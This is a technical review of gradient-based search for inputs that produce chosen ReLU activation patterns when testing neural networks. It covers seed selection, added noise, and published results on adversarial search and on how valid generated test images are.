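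Neurons can pull in opposite directions at the current input even though another input satisfies them all. Take two hidden neurons with outputs p = ReLU(x) and q = ReLU(x − 1), and two later neurons with pre-activations

zA = p − 2 and zB = −p + 3q.

The target pattern has both later neurons on, and every x above 2 produces it. At x = 0.5, both are off. Raising x slightly raises zA and lowers zB by the same amount, so the changes in the two loss terms cancel and the search stops. Beyond x = 1, the two terms would no longer conflict, because q switches on and zB starts to rise too.

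Dividing each term by the length of its gradient doesn't help here, since both gradients already have length 1. Temporarily giving neuron A more weight does help, because the search then moves right until q is on. A tester can detect this cause by computing the gradient of each chosen neuron separately. If the gradients are nonzero but sum to zero, the requirements cancel out.

For a first-layer target, such a cancellation proves that no input meets all the margins, but for a deeper target it proves nothing.

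### Limits on pixels and distance

A limit on the input can block the search from reaching suitable inputs, even if they are within the limit. (If the limit excludes every suitable input, the target is infeasible.) Suppose a neuron should be on and its pre-activation is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 1, which equals |x| − 1. If x may range from −0.5 to 2, every allowed x above 1 is suitable. A search from −0.2 moves left, because |x| grows in that direction, and clipping stops it at −0.5. Without the limit, it would have continued past −1 and succeeded. The quickest test for this cause is to lift the limit temporarily and see whether the search gets further.

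The way a program enforces the limit can also stall the search. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes a method that lets the stored pixel values grow freely and clips them only when passing them to the network. If the maximum is 1, the network receives 1 whether the stored value is 1.5 or 1.4. The gradient for that pixel is zero, so it gives the search no signal to darken the pixel, even if a darker one would be better. Clipping the stored image after each step avoids this, as does the tanh substitution described earlier.

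Changing the optimiser may not help much with any of these problems. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* reports experiments in which plain gradient descent, gradient descent with momentum and Adam (which adapts the step size for each variable) found equally good solutions.

### How often a search fails although a solution exists

Failure rates are hard to interpret when nobody knows whether a solution exists. Song, Fan and Lafferty (2019), in *Surfing*, avoided this by using problems with a known solution. They trained generator networks, which turn a short list of numbers into a picture, on small images of clothing. For each trial they chose a random input, generated its picture and ran Adam from another random input to find one that produced the same picture. They counted a search as successful if it came within 0.01 of the original input.

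The table shows the percentage of 300 searches that succeeded in each setting. All the networks had the same layer structure, but Song and colleagues trained them differently. VAE stands for variational autoencoder, and the other three are versions of the generative adversarial network, in which a generator is trained to produce outputs that a second network classifies as real data.

| Training method | 5 inputs | 10 inputs | 20 inputs |
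|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 99.3 | 100 | 100 |
| DCGAN | 50.3 | 69.3 | 67.7 |
| WGAN | 48.3 | 75.0 | 91.0 |
| WGAN-GP | 46.7 | 63.7 | 69.7 |

The same kind of search rarely failed on one network and failed about half the time on another, so training can matter as much as architecture. These rates don't apply directly to target patterns, because the searches had to match exact values and worked with at most 20 inputs, whereas an image has hundreds or thousands of pixels.

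Song and colleagues also prove that before training, when the weights are random, the search with high probability has no dead ends outside a small ball around zero, provided each layer is sufficiently wider than the one before. To use this result, they save copies of the network throughout training, solve the problem on the untrained copy and use each solution as the starting point for the next copy. This raised the success rates of the three adversarial methods to between 86.7 and 100 per cent. The method requires copies saved during training, which testers of a finished classifier seldom have.

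### Choosing activation signs during the search

Yu and Gao's activation-descent regularisation addresses both the zero gradient and the dead ends by treating the activation signs as separate variables. It gives every hidden neuron a switch ν, which is 1 for on and 0 for off, and replaces the neuron's output ReLU(z) with ν·z. The network's output stays the same if all the switches agree with the actual signs; otherwise, it is the output of the affine function for a different activation pattern.

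The method then has to decide which switches to change. In the one-input example at x = 0, the hidden neuron has a pre-activation of −1. Turning its switch on would pass this −1 to the next neuron and lower that neuron's pre-activation from −0.5 to −1.5. The derivative with respect to the switch is therefore −1, which seems to be a reason to leave the neuron off. Yu and Gao divide this derivative by the neuron's own pre-activation, and −1/−1 is +1, so they turn the switch on. This is the better choice, because the hidden neuron will pass on a positive number once x is large enough to activate it. (Their printed gradient formula includes the division, but differentiating their objective in the ordinary way would not produce it. In this example, a program that relied on ordinary differentiation would push the switch towards off.)

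Gradient steps need variables that can change gradually, so Yu and Gao replace each switch with a number η between 0 and 1 and multiply z by the sigmoid

s(η) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(η − ½))).

The sigmoid rises from nearly 0 to nearly 1 around η = ½, and α sets how steeply. The resulting surrogate network has the same weights as the original, and its output responds to changes in η. The search can therefore detect how a different pattern would affect the output before any neuron flips.

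The surrogate is useful only if the input eventually produces the signs that the switches describe. A penalty takes care of that. A neuron adds nothing to the penalty if η and the actual sign agree. If they disagree, it adds

(|z| / length of the neuron's gradient) · |η − ½|.

The search minimises the negative of the desired output plus β times the sum of these penalties. Each round updates the image, then the switches, then β. β grows while the disagreement is noticeable and shrinks once there is almost none.

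Suppose η has reached 0.6 in the one-input example and α is 2,000, the value Yu and Gao used. The sigmoid is then practically 1, and the next neuron's surrogate pre-activation is (x − 1) − 0.5. Its gradient with respect to x is 1, whereas the real network's is 0. The penalty is 1 · 0.1 = 0.1 at x = 0 and falls to zero as x approaches 1. Both terms therefore push x higher, and once x passes 1, the surrogate and the real network match.

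Raising the steepness α makes the surrogate closer to the real network but leaves more switches with almost no gradient. With α = 20, a switch at 0.6 passes on only 88 per cent of the neuron's value, and one at 0.4 still passes on 12 per cent, so the surrogate differs considerably from the real network. With α = 2,000 the match is close, but the sigmoid is so flat away from ½ that only switches very near ½ have a useful gradient. Yu and Gao add random noise to the switches when the gradients become tiny. When they maximised the output of small random networks, α = 20 gave an average of 25.84, worse than plain gradient descent's 40.58, while α = 2,000 did better.

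### What Yu and Gao measured

Their main experiments are adversarial attacks on image classifiers. These compare the method with the fast gradient sign method and with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated steps using only the sign of the gradient and returns the image to the permitted range after each one. Pixels could change by up to 0.2 on MNIST, 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on ImageNet. The new method had the highest success rate in every comparison, but PGD came close on normally trained networks.

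The gap was much wider on networks trained to withstand attacks. On MNIST, this training cut PGD's success rate from 96.78 to 4.92 per cent, while the new method succeeded on 27.93 per cent of the images. So for at least 23 per cent of the images, a suitable change existed within the limit but PGD failed to find it.

Each step of the new method took about 17 times as long as a PGD step on MNIST, 13 times as long on CIFAR-10 and 6 times as long on ImageNet. The ImageNet figure is lower partly because the method used switches only for the last layer of a large network and treated the earlier layers as ordinary gradient descent does. Yu and Gao let PGD run until it converged, but they don't report using the extra time to restart it from new points, which might have narrowed the gap.

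In Yu and Gao's tests on random networks of three sizes, the method's best values were 8.3, 4.5 and 5.2 per cent higher than those of plain gradient descent. The values dropped when they stopped the penalty from moving the input, so pulling the input towards the chosen pattern contributed to the gain.

All of this is indirect evidence for a tester with a target pattern, because the method optimises an output and uses whatever patterns help, whereas the tester has fixed the pattern in advance. One could replace the output with the negative of the margin loss and let the switches set the signs of the neurons that the target leaves open, but Yu and Gao didn't test this.

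If the target fixes every sign, the tester can set all the switches to match it from the start. Every surrogate pre-activation is then an affine function of the input, so the margin loss is convex and has no false minima. An input that meets all the margins in the surrogate also has the target pattern in the real network. This amounts to solving the linear program for a full pattern by gradient steps. This approach doesn't work for a partial target that leaves signs open in earlier layers, where Yu and Gao's method would be most useful.

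### Region boundaries in large networks

In a December 2025 paper, Tong and colleagues also search for the input with the highest output, but they target networks with up to eight hidden layers of 10,000 neurons. In networks that large, switches for every neuron would add many variables. Their method keeps the ordinary gradient and uses the region boundaries only to set the length of each step.

Their program makes a trial move along the gradient and records how much each neuron's pre-activation z changes. If the change is Δz, the neuron should reach zero after −z/Δz times the trial move. The smallest non-negative value of −z/Δz across the neurons, u, is the distance to the nearest boundary in multiples of the trial move. This distance is an estimate because pre-activations in deeper layers change in proportion to the size of the move only as long as no earlier neuron flips.

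Tong and colleagues use a rule called a linear region valve, which lengthens the planned step if it is short compared with this distance. Suppose the gradient has length 0.01 and u is 5, so the boundary is 0.05 away. With a learning rate of 1, the planned step has length 0.01 and stays inside the region. The valve replaces it with a step of length 5, enough to cross about 100 regions of that size. The rule is meant for deep networks, whose gradients can become so small that the search barely moves.

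The experiment compared the program with the valve, the program without it, and two other methods. One was plain projected gradient ascent, which has neither the valve nor restarts with added noise. The other, SimplexWalk, solves a linear program to find the best input in the current region, moves just past it and repeats. The experiment covered 36 combinations of input size, depth and width, with 20 networks for each and two hours per run.

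Both new versions did better overall than plain gradient ascent. The valve helped with 100 or 1,000 inputs and with six or eight hidden layers, made no difference with 10 inputs, and made results worse with two hidden layers. SimplexWalk improved when run for longer and did best on some of the smallest networks, where the extra computation in each step was worthwhile. In one network with six hidden layers, the version without the valve made poor progress at low learning rates, while adding the valve made the result depend much less on the rate.

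For a target pattern, the distance estimate is more useful than the valve. Tong and colleagues can use the best input from any region, so a step across 100 regions does little harm. A tester who needs one particular region could easily step over it. The same estimate could instead be used to shorten steps that would cross too many boundaries, but Tong and colleagues have no such rule yet, and both of their versions did worse at very high learning rates.

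Despite the paper's title, the networks in these tests were untrained and had random weights. Tong and colleagues chose random networks to match earlier comparisons and consider them more representative than networks trained for specific functions. The methods could rank differently on a trained classifier, since training made the search much harder in some of Song and colleagues' networks.

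## Why does it help to start near the target pattern and add small perturbations?

A seed near the target pattern leaves fewer signs to change and is more likely to have a gradient that leads to the target. If the gradient vanishes, a small random perturbation helps only if it reaches an input where the gradient isn't zero, so noise helps most when the seed is already close. Both points rest mostly on reasoning, because no published experiment seems to have compared how often a search reaches a target pattern from near and far seeds, or with and without noise.

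### Three measures of nearness

The Hamming distance from a seed to a target pattern is the number of neurons with the wrong sign, excluding those the target marks with a star. The total shortfall is the margin loss at the seed, so it also reflects how far each neuron is from its margin. The pixel distance is the size of the smallest change to the seed that produces the pattern.

The best seed can differ depending on the measure. Suppose the target for the first layer of the small network is again plus, plus, minus, with a margin of 0.1. The last column shows how many steps of size 0.1 the search takes to meet all the margins.

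| Seed | z1, z2, z3 | Wrong signs | Total shortfall | Pixel distance | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | 14, −4, −1 | 1 | 4.1 | 2 | 11 |
| (0, 1) | 1, −2, 1 | 2 | 3.2 | 1 | 4 |
| (−0.8, −0.4) | −3.6, 0.8, 0.4 | 2 | 4.2 | 0.87 | 2 |

The seed (3, 2) has the fewest wrong signs, (0, 1) has the smallest shortfall, and (−0.8, −0.4) is closest in pixels. The shortfall at (−0.8, −0.4) is large because z1 is −3.6, but z1 changes by 4.1 per unit of distance, so a short move is enough. At (3, 2), only neuron 2 has the wrong sign, but z2 is −4 and changes by only 2 per unit. In this example, seeds that are closer in pixels need fewer steps, and the seed with the fewest wrong signs needs the most.

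The Hamming distance and the shortfall need only one run of the network per seed. The exact pixel distance is much harder to compute because it requires solving an optimisation problem for every seed. A faster estimate divides each wrong neuron's absolute pre-activation by the length of its gradient, giving that neuron's distance to flipping, and takes the largest of these distances. For first-layer neurons, this estimate never exceeds the true distance, and for the three seeds above the two are equal. For deeper neurons, it is only a rough guide.

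The one-input example from the previous section shows that the measures that take less compute can miss how far a seed is from a suitable input. The hidden neuron computes h = ReLU(x − 1), and the target is to turn on a neuron with the pre-activation h − 0.5. That pre-activation is −0.5 at both x = 0 and x = 0.95, so both seeds have one wrong sign and a shortfall of 0.6. But the first seed is 1.5 away from a suitable input and the second is only 0.55 away. Only the hidden neuron's pre-activation differs between them, at −1 for the first seed and −0.05 for the second. Neither measure includes it because the target doesn't fix the hidden neuron's sign.

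Ranking real data by Hamming distance is still a sensible way to find inputs that the network processes alike. *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (2026) ranks training examples by the share of hidden neurons whose signs match those of a given input. On this scale, the inputs (0, 1) and (0, −1) of the small network have a similarity of 1/6. The paper uses the ranking to find training labels that are likely to affect a prediction, because inputs with similar patterns should lie in regions with similar affine functions. A tester could instead use it to choose seeds, with the target pattern in place of the input's pattern.

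### Why a near seed helps

Neurons that already meet their margins add nothing to the loss, so the search only has to change the others. With fewer neurons contributing to the loss, it is also less likely that two of them require opposite changes to the image. Neurons that start with the right sign can still flip during the search, and they then add to the loss too.

Starting near the target pattern can also help the search avoid crossing region boundaries. The search must cross at least one boundary for each first-layer neuron that has the wrong sign, and each crossing can change the gradients of all the deeper neurons.

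Convexity gives a stronger reason to prefer a seed whose early layers are already right. Suppose the target fixes all first-layer signs and some second-layer signs, and the seed has the right first-layer signs. The inputs with those first-layer signs form a convex set, on which every second-layer pre-activation is affine. The margin loss is therefore convex on this set. If some input meets all the margins, the loss falls along the straight line from the seed to that input, and the gradient can't be zero anywhere in the set until all the margins are met. A long step may still take the search out of the set, where this guarantee no longer holds.

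The difficulty of the search therefore depends on where the wrong signs are, not only on how many there are. If two signs are wrong in the last layer, the problem is still convex as long as the earlier signs don't change, whereas two wrong signs in the first layer may mean that the deeper gradients at the seed are misleading or zero. A tester could account for this by weighting early layers more heavily in the Hamming distance, although nobody seems to have tested this.

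### When the nearest seed is a bad choice

A small Hamming distance doesn't show that the remaining signs can change to match the target. In the small network, no input turns off all three first-layer neurons at once, yet every input with the signs minus, minus, plus is one sign away from that pattern. If that pattern were the target, a tester who ranks seeds by Hamming distance would find thousands that score well, even though no perturbation could produce it.

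The last wrong neuron can also mislead the search when the target is feasible. Suppose the input is a single number x and the target has five neurons on, with the pre-activations

x + 0.5, 2 − x, 2.1 − x, 2.2 − x and |x| − 1.

The last neuron is in the second layer and adds ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), which gives |x|. Every x between 1 and 2 produces the target pattern. At x = −0.2, only the last neuron doesn't match the pattern. Its gradient moves the search left because |x| grows in that direction. At x = −0.5, the first neuron falls short of its margin and its gradient cancels the last neuron's, so the search stops there.

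At x = 3, three neurons are wrong: 2 − x, 2.1 − x and 2.2 − x. All three push x down, and with a step size of 0.1 the search reaches 1.9 in four steps, where all five neurons are on. This seed succeeds with three wrong signs, although the seed with only one fails. It is therefore safer to try several different good seeds than to use all the steps on the nearest one.

### How the concolic tester chooses

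DeepConcolic, the tool that alternates between running the network and solving linear programs, has an explicit rule for matching seeds with targets. In *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks*, Sun and colleagues compare every stored input with every requirement that no stored input meets yet. If the requirement is to switch on neuron i in layer k, the score of an input x is

c_k · z_i(x),

where c_k is a positive factor for the layer. The tool picks the pair of input and requirement with the highest score. For a neuron that is off for all stored inputs, this is the pair whose pre-activation is closest to zero after scaling.

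The factor corrects for differences in the size of pre-activations between layers. Sun and colleagues give the example of two neighbouring layers whose lowest values are −10 and −100. A neuron at −2 in the second layer may then be closer to switching on than a neuron at −1 in the first. They estimate the factors from a large sample of inputs so that average values in all layers have the same magnitude.

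Suppose (0, 1) is the only stored input for the small network. Neurons 2 and 5 are off and both have a pre-activation of −2, so without the factor they would tie. Over the four inputs in the first table, the average absolute pre-activation is about 2.1 in the first layer and 8.8 in the second. If each layer's factor is one divided by its average, neuron 2 scores −0.94 and neuron 5 scores −0.23. The tool would try neuron 5 first, which is the right choice because turning on neuron 5 takes a move of about 0.12, while turning on neuron 2 takes a move of 1.

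The rule for sign-sign coverage is cruder. To flip a neuron in the later layer, the tool picks the neuron in the earlier layer whose pre-activation is closest to zero, without checking whether flipping that neuron can flip the later one. At (3, −1), for example, the first-layer pre-activations are 11, 2 and −4, so the tool picks neuron 2 as the partner for neuron 4. But if neuron 2 turns off while neurons 1 and 3 keep their signs, neuron 4 can't turn off. Switching off neuron 1 does allow neuron 4 to turn off, even though neuron 1's pre-activation is the furthest from zero.

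Sun and colleagues describe these rules as heuristics that work well in their experiments and mention that alternatives exist, but they don't compare them with choosing a seed at random. They consider DeepConcolic's ability to reach good coverage from a single input an advantage, and they start their neuron coverage tests from one input. For sign-sign coverage, however, they started with 1,000 sampled images to improve performance. This suggests that seeds matter more as the target fixes more signs, but they don't report the sign-sign result for a single seed.

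Each valid new test also joins the stored inputs and can become the seed for a later target, so a target that was far from every original image may become reachable. *Abstraction and Symbolic Execution of Deep Neural Networks with Bayesian Approximation* (2021) uses the same scheme for a different kind of target, in which a hidden feature's value must lie in a given interval. It chooses the seed using "some heuristics", giving closeness to the target as an example, and then solves for the input nearest to that seed that meets the target.

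Pei and colleagues found it much harder to get a first disagreement between networks from a given seed than to get more afterwards, which fits with reusing successful inputs. Their searches aimed at disagreements, so this is only an analogy for target patterns.

### What it costs to scan a dataset

A tester with a large collection of images can search it directly for the pattern nearest the target. The scan runs each image through the network once and records the signs. A gradient search with 500 steps needs 500 forward passes and about as much computation again for the gradients, so scanning 60,000 images takes about as much computation as 60 such searches. The tester scans once per network and can then use the recorded signs for every target.

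Storing the signs also takes little space. For a network with 27,000 ReLU neurons, the signs for 60,000 images take up about 200 megabytes at one bit each. A processor can compare 64 signs at a time, so checking all the images against a full target takes about 25 million comparisons, usually well under a second. To rank by shortfall, the tester has to store the pre-activations, which take 32 times as much space at 32 bits each. For a partial target, the tester needs only the values of the chosen neurons.

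Scanning for targets that involve two inputs takes much more computation. Sign-sign coverage requires a suitable pair, and 60,000 images form about 1.8 billion pairs. The 1,000 images that Sun and colleagues sampled form only 499,500.

If the scan finds an image with the target pattern, the tester doesn't need a search at all. Otherwise, it makes sense to take the few dozen images with the smallest shortfall and compute each chosen neuron's gradient for them. Seeds for which a neuron in the wrong state has a zero gradient can go to the bottom of the list. This check takes little effort compared with failed searches. *DeepFault* took an average of 1 second to produce an MNIST image and 24.3 seconds to produce a CIFAR-10 image, and took longer for deeper neurons, even though its algorithm changes the image only once.

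### Noise added to the seed

"Small perturbation" can refer to three different things in this context:

- random noise that the program adds to the seed before the search,
- random noise that it adds during the search when the gradient has nearly vanished,
- a limit on how far the final image may differ from the seed.

Only the first two can help a search that is stuck. The limit restricts the search and may cause it to fail.

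In the one-input example, the search fails from x = 0.95 because the hidden neuron is off and the gradient is zero. Suppose the program adds noise drawn uniformly from between −0.1 and 0.1. The hidden neuron turns on if the noise exceeds 0.05, which has a probability of 0.05/0.2 = 1/4. The chance that at least one of ten independent tries turns it on is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94 per cent. Once it is on, the search can follow the gradient to turn on the next neuron. From 1.02, for example, this takes five steps of size 0.1.

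From x = 0, the same noise reaches 0.1 at most, so no number of tries will turn on the hidden neuron. Noise of up to 2 in either direction would turn it on with a probability of 1/4, but if x were a pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, noise that large would amount to replacing the pixel. The program could also let the noise build up instead of starting from x = 0 each time. After 300 rounds of noise of up to 0.1, x would typically have moved by about 1, but half the time in the wrong direction.

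In an image with many pixels, random noise is weaker still, because the effects of the pixels largely cancel out. For example, if a first-layer neuron has 784 weights, each either 0.05 or −0.05, uniform noise of up to ±0.1 per pixel changes its pre-activation by about 0.08 (one standard deviation). If every pixel instead moves by 0.1 in the direction that helps, the pre-activation rises by 3.9, almost 50 times as much. With random noise, a neuron whose pre-activation is −0.3 turns on in only about one of 10,000 draws.

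Ma and colleagues made noisy MNIST copies that produced all four sign settings for very few neuron pairs, which somewhat supports this calculation.

Noise is more likely to work when many neurons could restore the gradient. Suppose a stuck neuron receives input from 64 inactive neurons, each of which independently has a 1 per cent chance of turning on in each draw. At least one turns on in 47 per cent of draws, but it helps only if its weight to the stuck neuron has the right sign. If the stuck neuron should turn on and the weight is negative, the gradient will switch the earlier neuron off again.

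A directed change often works better than noise, because first-layer neurons have a usable gradient even when they are off. The tester can pick an inactive first-layer neuron with a suitable weight and temporarily change the search target to turning that neuron on. In the one-input example, this moves the search from x = 0 to x = 1.1 in 11 steps, after which the original target has a gradient again. In a deeper network, the tester may have to repeat this layer by layer, and turning on the chosen neuron may disturb others.

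### Restarting from another seed

If adding noise doesn't move the search to a point with a useful gradient, the tester needs a different seed. If each seed independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Song and colleagues' searches from random starting points succeeded about half the time on one kind of generator network. At that rate, at least one of five independent searches would succeed 97 per cent of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because some targets are hard to reach from almost anywhere.

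In an example from the DeepConcolic tutorial, Berthier and colleagues started from a single seed, a random recording of 561 motion measurements, and looked for inputs that switch on each of three neurons in the last layer. The tool changed 4 measurements for the first neuron, 10 for the second and 1 for the third. A seed that is good for one target may be poor for another, so a tester should choose the seed separately for each target.

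A limit on the total change makes the choice of seed more important. At x = 0.95, noise of up to 0.1 can restore the gradient, but if x may change by at most 0.1 in total, it can't rise above 1.05 and so can't reach the target. In the earlier example with three seeds, a distance limit of 0.9 rules out (3, 2) and (0, 1) and leaves only (−0.8, −0.4). Under a strict limit, the seed must be close in pixels, and wrong signs matter less.

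### Noise when the gradient nearly vanishes

The theory of adding noise during the search is well developed, but it deals with a different obstacle, the saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the function still falls in some direction. The function x1² − x2² has one at (0, 0). Gradient descent from (1, 0) moves straight to (0, 0) and stays there, because the gradient never has a component along x2. If noise moves x2 to 0.001, each step of size 0.1 multiplies x2 by 1.2. After 38 steps x2 is about 1, and the search is far from the saddle point.

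*Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2017) shows that this matters even if the search doesn't start exactly on such a line. Plain gradient descent almost always escapes saddle points eventually, but it can take exponential time, even on fairly ordinary functions with natural random starting points. With added noise, it finds an approximate local minimum in polynomial time.

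Jin, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently*, analyse a version called perturbed gradient descent. It works as follows.

1. Take ordinary gradient steps.
2. If the gradient is shorter than a threshold and the last noise was long enough ago, save the current point and add noise drawn uniformly from a small ball.
3. Continue with ordinary gradient steps for a set number of rounds.
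4. If the function has not fallen by a set amount by then, return the saved point. Otherwise go back to step 1.

The noise helps the search escape a saddle point because the points from which gradient descent would stay stuck form a thin band around it, so a random displacement is very unlikely to land in that band.

The guarantee is that the method finds a point where the gradient is no longer than ε and the function hardly curves downwards in any direction. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of steps is at most proportional to

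ℓ · (f(x₀) − f\*) / ε²,

where f(x₀) is the starting value, f\* is the lowest possible value and ℓ limits how fast the gradient can change. An earlier analysis had needed a number of steps that grew at least with the fourth power of the number of variables d. For 784 pixels, d⁴ is about 380 billion, while the new bound contains (log d)⁴, which is about 2,000. (These are growth rates without their constants, not predicted step counts.) *On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning* (2019) extends the result to gradients estimated from random samples, at the price of a bound that grows with 1/ε⁴. A search for a test image can compute its gradient exactly and doesn't need that extension.

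### Why the guarantee doesn't carry over to ReLU networks

Jin and colleagues mention deep learning as an application, but their theorem requires a smooth function, one whose gradient and curvature both change at a limited rate. The margin loss of a ReLU network doesn't meet this condition at region boundaries. In the one-input example, the gradient jumps from 0 just below x = 1 to −1 just above it. Points on either side can be arbitrarily close, so no finite ℓ limits the gradient's rate of change.

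Even without this problem, the guarantee wouldn't help at x = 0. The gradient there is zero and the loss doesn't curve downwards, so x = 0 already meets the definition of a satisfactory end point. By Jin and colleagues' definition it is even a local minimum, since no nearby point has a lower loss. Their method would add noise and, when the loss didn't fall, return x = 0.

The theorem's noise is also too small for this purpose. Near a saddle point, curvature makes a tiny displacement grow, so the theorem can draw its noise from a very small ball. With ℓ = 1, ε = 0.01 and a step size of at most 1, the ball's radius is less than 0.0001. On a flat stretch of a ReLU network, nothing makes the displacement grow, so the noise has to be large enough to reach the next boundary. From x = 0.95, that boundary is 0.05 away, over 500 times the radius.

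The rule for when to add noise also works poorly for ReLU networks. Yu and Gao point out that it would add noise wherever the current region is flat enough, whether or not a saddle point is near. It can also fail to add noise when the search is stuck, because a ReLU search can jump back and forth around a dead end where the gradient is large on both sides and so never falls below the threshold.

Replacing ReLU with a smooth approximation satisfies the theorem but hardly helps the search. A common choice, log(1 + exp(10z))/10, is close to ReLU when z is far from zero. In the one-input example, its slope at x = 0 is about 0.00005. With a step size of 0.1, a search would take about 22,000 steps to get from x = 0 to x = 1. It would take only one or two from x = 0.95, so whether the search is practical still depends on the starting point.

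### Indirect evidence

Yu and Gao came closest to a controlled test of noise. Their method adds noise to its activation switches instead of the image, at most once every 25 steps in the tests on random networks. Removing the noise lowered the highest output the method found by 1.9 per cent in the smallest network and by 4.1 and 4.3 per cent in the two larger ones. They also tried ordinary perturbed gradient descent and describe its performance as limited, which they attribute to the piecewise gradients of ReLU networks.

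Adding noise to the switches can help in cases where adding it to the image doesn't. Suppose that at x = 0 in the one-input example, the hidden neuron's switch is at 0.45, just below the ½ at which it turns on. Noise of up to 0.1 lifts it above ½ with probability 1/4, however far x is from the boundary. The search then gets a gradient that moves x towards 1. But the experiment measured the size of an output, not whether the search produced a chosen pattern.

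Tong and colleagues' results on large random networks also favour noise. Even without the valve, their method restarts with added noise, and this version did better overall than plain gradient ascent. But that comparison doesn't separate the effect of the noise from that of restarting, and it too concerns finding the highest output.

The best evidence for starting near the target comes from Song and colleagues. Their searches succeeded more often when they started from the solution for the previous saved copy of the network, which was a solution to a slightly different problem. However, their goal was to match an exact output rather than a pattern of signs.

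Piat, Fadili and Jurie (2023), in *Exploring the Connection between Neuron Coverage and Adversarial Robustness in DNN Classifiers*, perturb images with both gradient steps and uniform noise, but they don't aim at activation patterns. They measure coverage by how evenly a neuron's pre-activations spread over a fixed interval across a batch of images. Their coverage attack changes all the images in the batch along the gradient of this measure, within a limit per pixel. No neuron has a target sign, so the attack has no success rate for reaching a pattern. All the attacks start from ordinary test images, and the results are classification accuracies.

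The table shows these accuracies for networks with standard training. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Fashion-MNIST contains small images of clothing.

| Change to the test images | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 93% | 82% |
| Uniform noise | 95% | 88% | 80% |
| Coverage attack | 92% | 91% | 81% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 34% | 27% | 20% |

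The coverage attack caused about as few errors as noise did, while a single gradient step aimed at the label caused many. Piat and colleagues also trained networks to have higher coverage. On SVHN, this raised accuracy under projected gradient descent attacks from 24 to 47 per cent, but networks trained on those attacks reached 88 per cent. They conclude that coverage is not a relevant measure of robustness. These results do not show whether noise or a closer seed would have helped a search reach a particular pattern.

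A direct test could use the patterns of held-out real images as targets. A real image produces each of these patterns, so any failure would be a failure of the search. For each target, the program could start from the nearest remaining image by each of the three measures and from a random one, with and without noise, using the same number of steps every time. With 1,000 targets, four kinds of seed, two noise settings and 500 steps per search, the test would take 4 million gradient computations, which is modest for a small MNIST network.

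## Are the generated images valid, and do they keep their class?

Most generated images are valid and keep their class, but a sizeable share are invalid or change class. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) asked people to judge images that DeepXplore had made by changing pixels along the gradient. Depending on the dataset, people recognised 77 to 90 per cent of the images, and 79 to 94 per cent of the recognisable ones kept their seed's class. Later tools search through a second network trained to generate realistic images. Their images are often easier to recognise than DeepXplore's, but many show a different class from the one the tester expects.

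All these figures describe images that a classifier got wrong. Nobody seems to have measured the same for images made to produce a chosen activation pattern, so the figures are only a rough guide to those images.

### What a pattern leaves open

A target pattern restricts an image very little. Suppose the first layer has 64 neurons and the image has 784 pixels. Then the pixels can change in at least 720 independent directions without changing any of the 64 pre-activations. Removing the part of random noise that the 64 neurons respond to leaves about 92 per cent of its squared length on average. As far as the pixel range allows, the remaining noise can be added to a picture of a digit without changing anything the network computes, so the noisy picture gets the same full pattern and the same label as the clean one.

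The search doesn't drift in those directions by itself, because for a first-layer target every gradient step is a weighted sum of the neurons' weight vectors. But it does spread the change over many pixels, regardless of how the resulting image looks. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.1 moves the image a distance of 2.80, and changing eight pixels from black to white moves it 2.83, so a limit on the total distance treats the two changes almost the same. The first usually leaves a legible digit on a speckled background, while the second could close the gap in a thin 5 and turn it into a 6.

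### Two separate requirements

Riccio and Tonella call an input valid if a person can confidently give it a label from the classifier's domain. A photograph of a car is invalid for an animal classifier, but the classifier will still label it as an animal. Classifiers normally accept any array of numbers of the right size, whereas a program that computes square roots can reject a negative number. Validity is a weaker requirement than realism, since a heavily edited photograph of a dog may look unreal and still be recognisable as a dog.

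Label preservation means the image still belongs to its seed's class. If a picture of a 5 turns into a clear 6, it is valid but hasn't kept its class.

Test generators need images that are valid and keep their class because they have no independent label for a new image. They use the label of its seed and report an error if the network gives another. An invalid image has no correct label, so a reported error doesn't show that the network is wrong. If a 5 has become a 6, the test reports an error when the network correctly labels the image 6, and passes the network when it wrongly labels the image 5.

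False alarms make up a larger share of the reported errors when the classifier is good. Suppose 100 of 1,000 generated images turn into clear examples of another class, and the network labels them all correctly but each is reported as an error. If the network mislabels 10 per cent of the other 900, then 90 of the 190 reported errors are real. If it mislabels only 1 per cent, 9 of 109 are real. This fits Riccio and Tonella's earlier finding that error-causing images are more likely to be invalid when the classifier under test is high quality.

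### What people saw in the images

Riccio and Tonella compared five test generators. DeepXplore and DLFuzz change pixels and include neuron coverage in their objectives. Sinvad and Feature Perturbations change values inside a network that generates images. DeepJanus converts a digit into a vector drawing, moves its control points and converts the drawing back into pixels.

Each tool had to produce 100 misclassified images for MNIST, 100 for SVHN and 20 for ImageNet. (DeepJanus had no suitable drawing model for ImageNet.) Every seed image showed a 5 or a pizza. Two of 220 people recruited online judged each image, either choosing a class or rejecting the image as outside the domain. Riccio and Tonella left out images on which the two judges disagreed.

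In the table, the first number is the percentage of images that were valid, and the second is the percentage of valid images that kept their class.

| Test generator | MNIST | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81 / 92 | 77 / 79 | 90 / 94 |
| DLFuzz | 100 / 99 | 96 / 50 | 100 / 95 |
| Sinvad | 100 / 58 | 90 / 9 | 60 / 83 |
| Feature Perturbations | 99 / 54 | 81 / 46 | 100 / 100 |
| DeepJanus | 100 / 93 | 61 / 9 | – |

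On SVHN, only 38 per cent of the valid images kept their class on average, and for two of the tools the figure was 9 per cent.

The percentages for DeepXplore correspond to about 69 confirmed errors among 100 MNIST images, 41 among 100 SVHN images and 17 among 20 ImageNet images. The SVHN count is low partly because the judges disagreed about 32 of its images.

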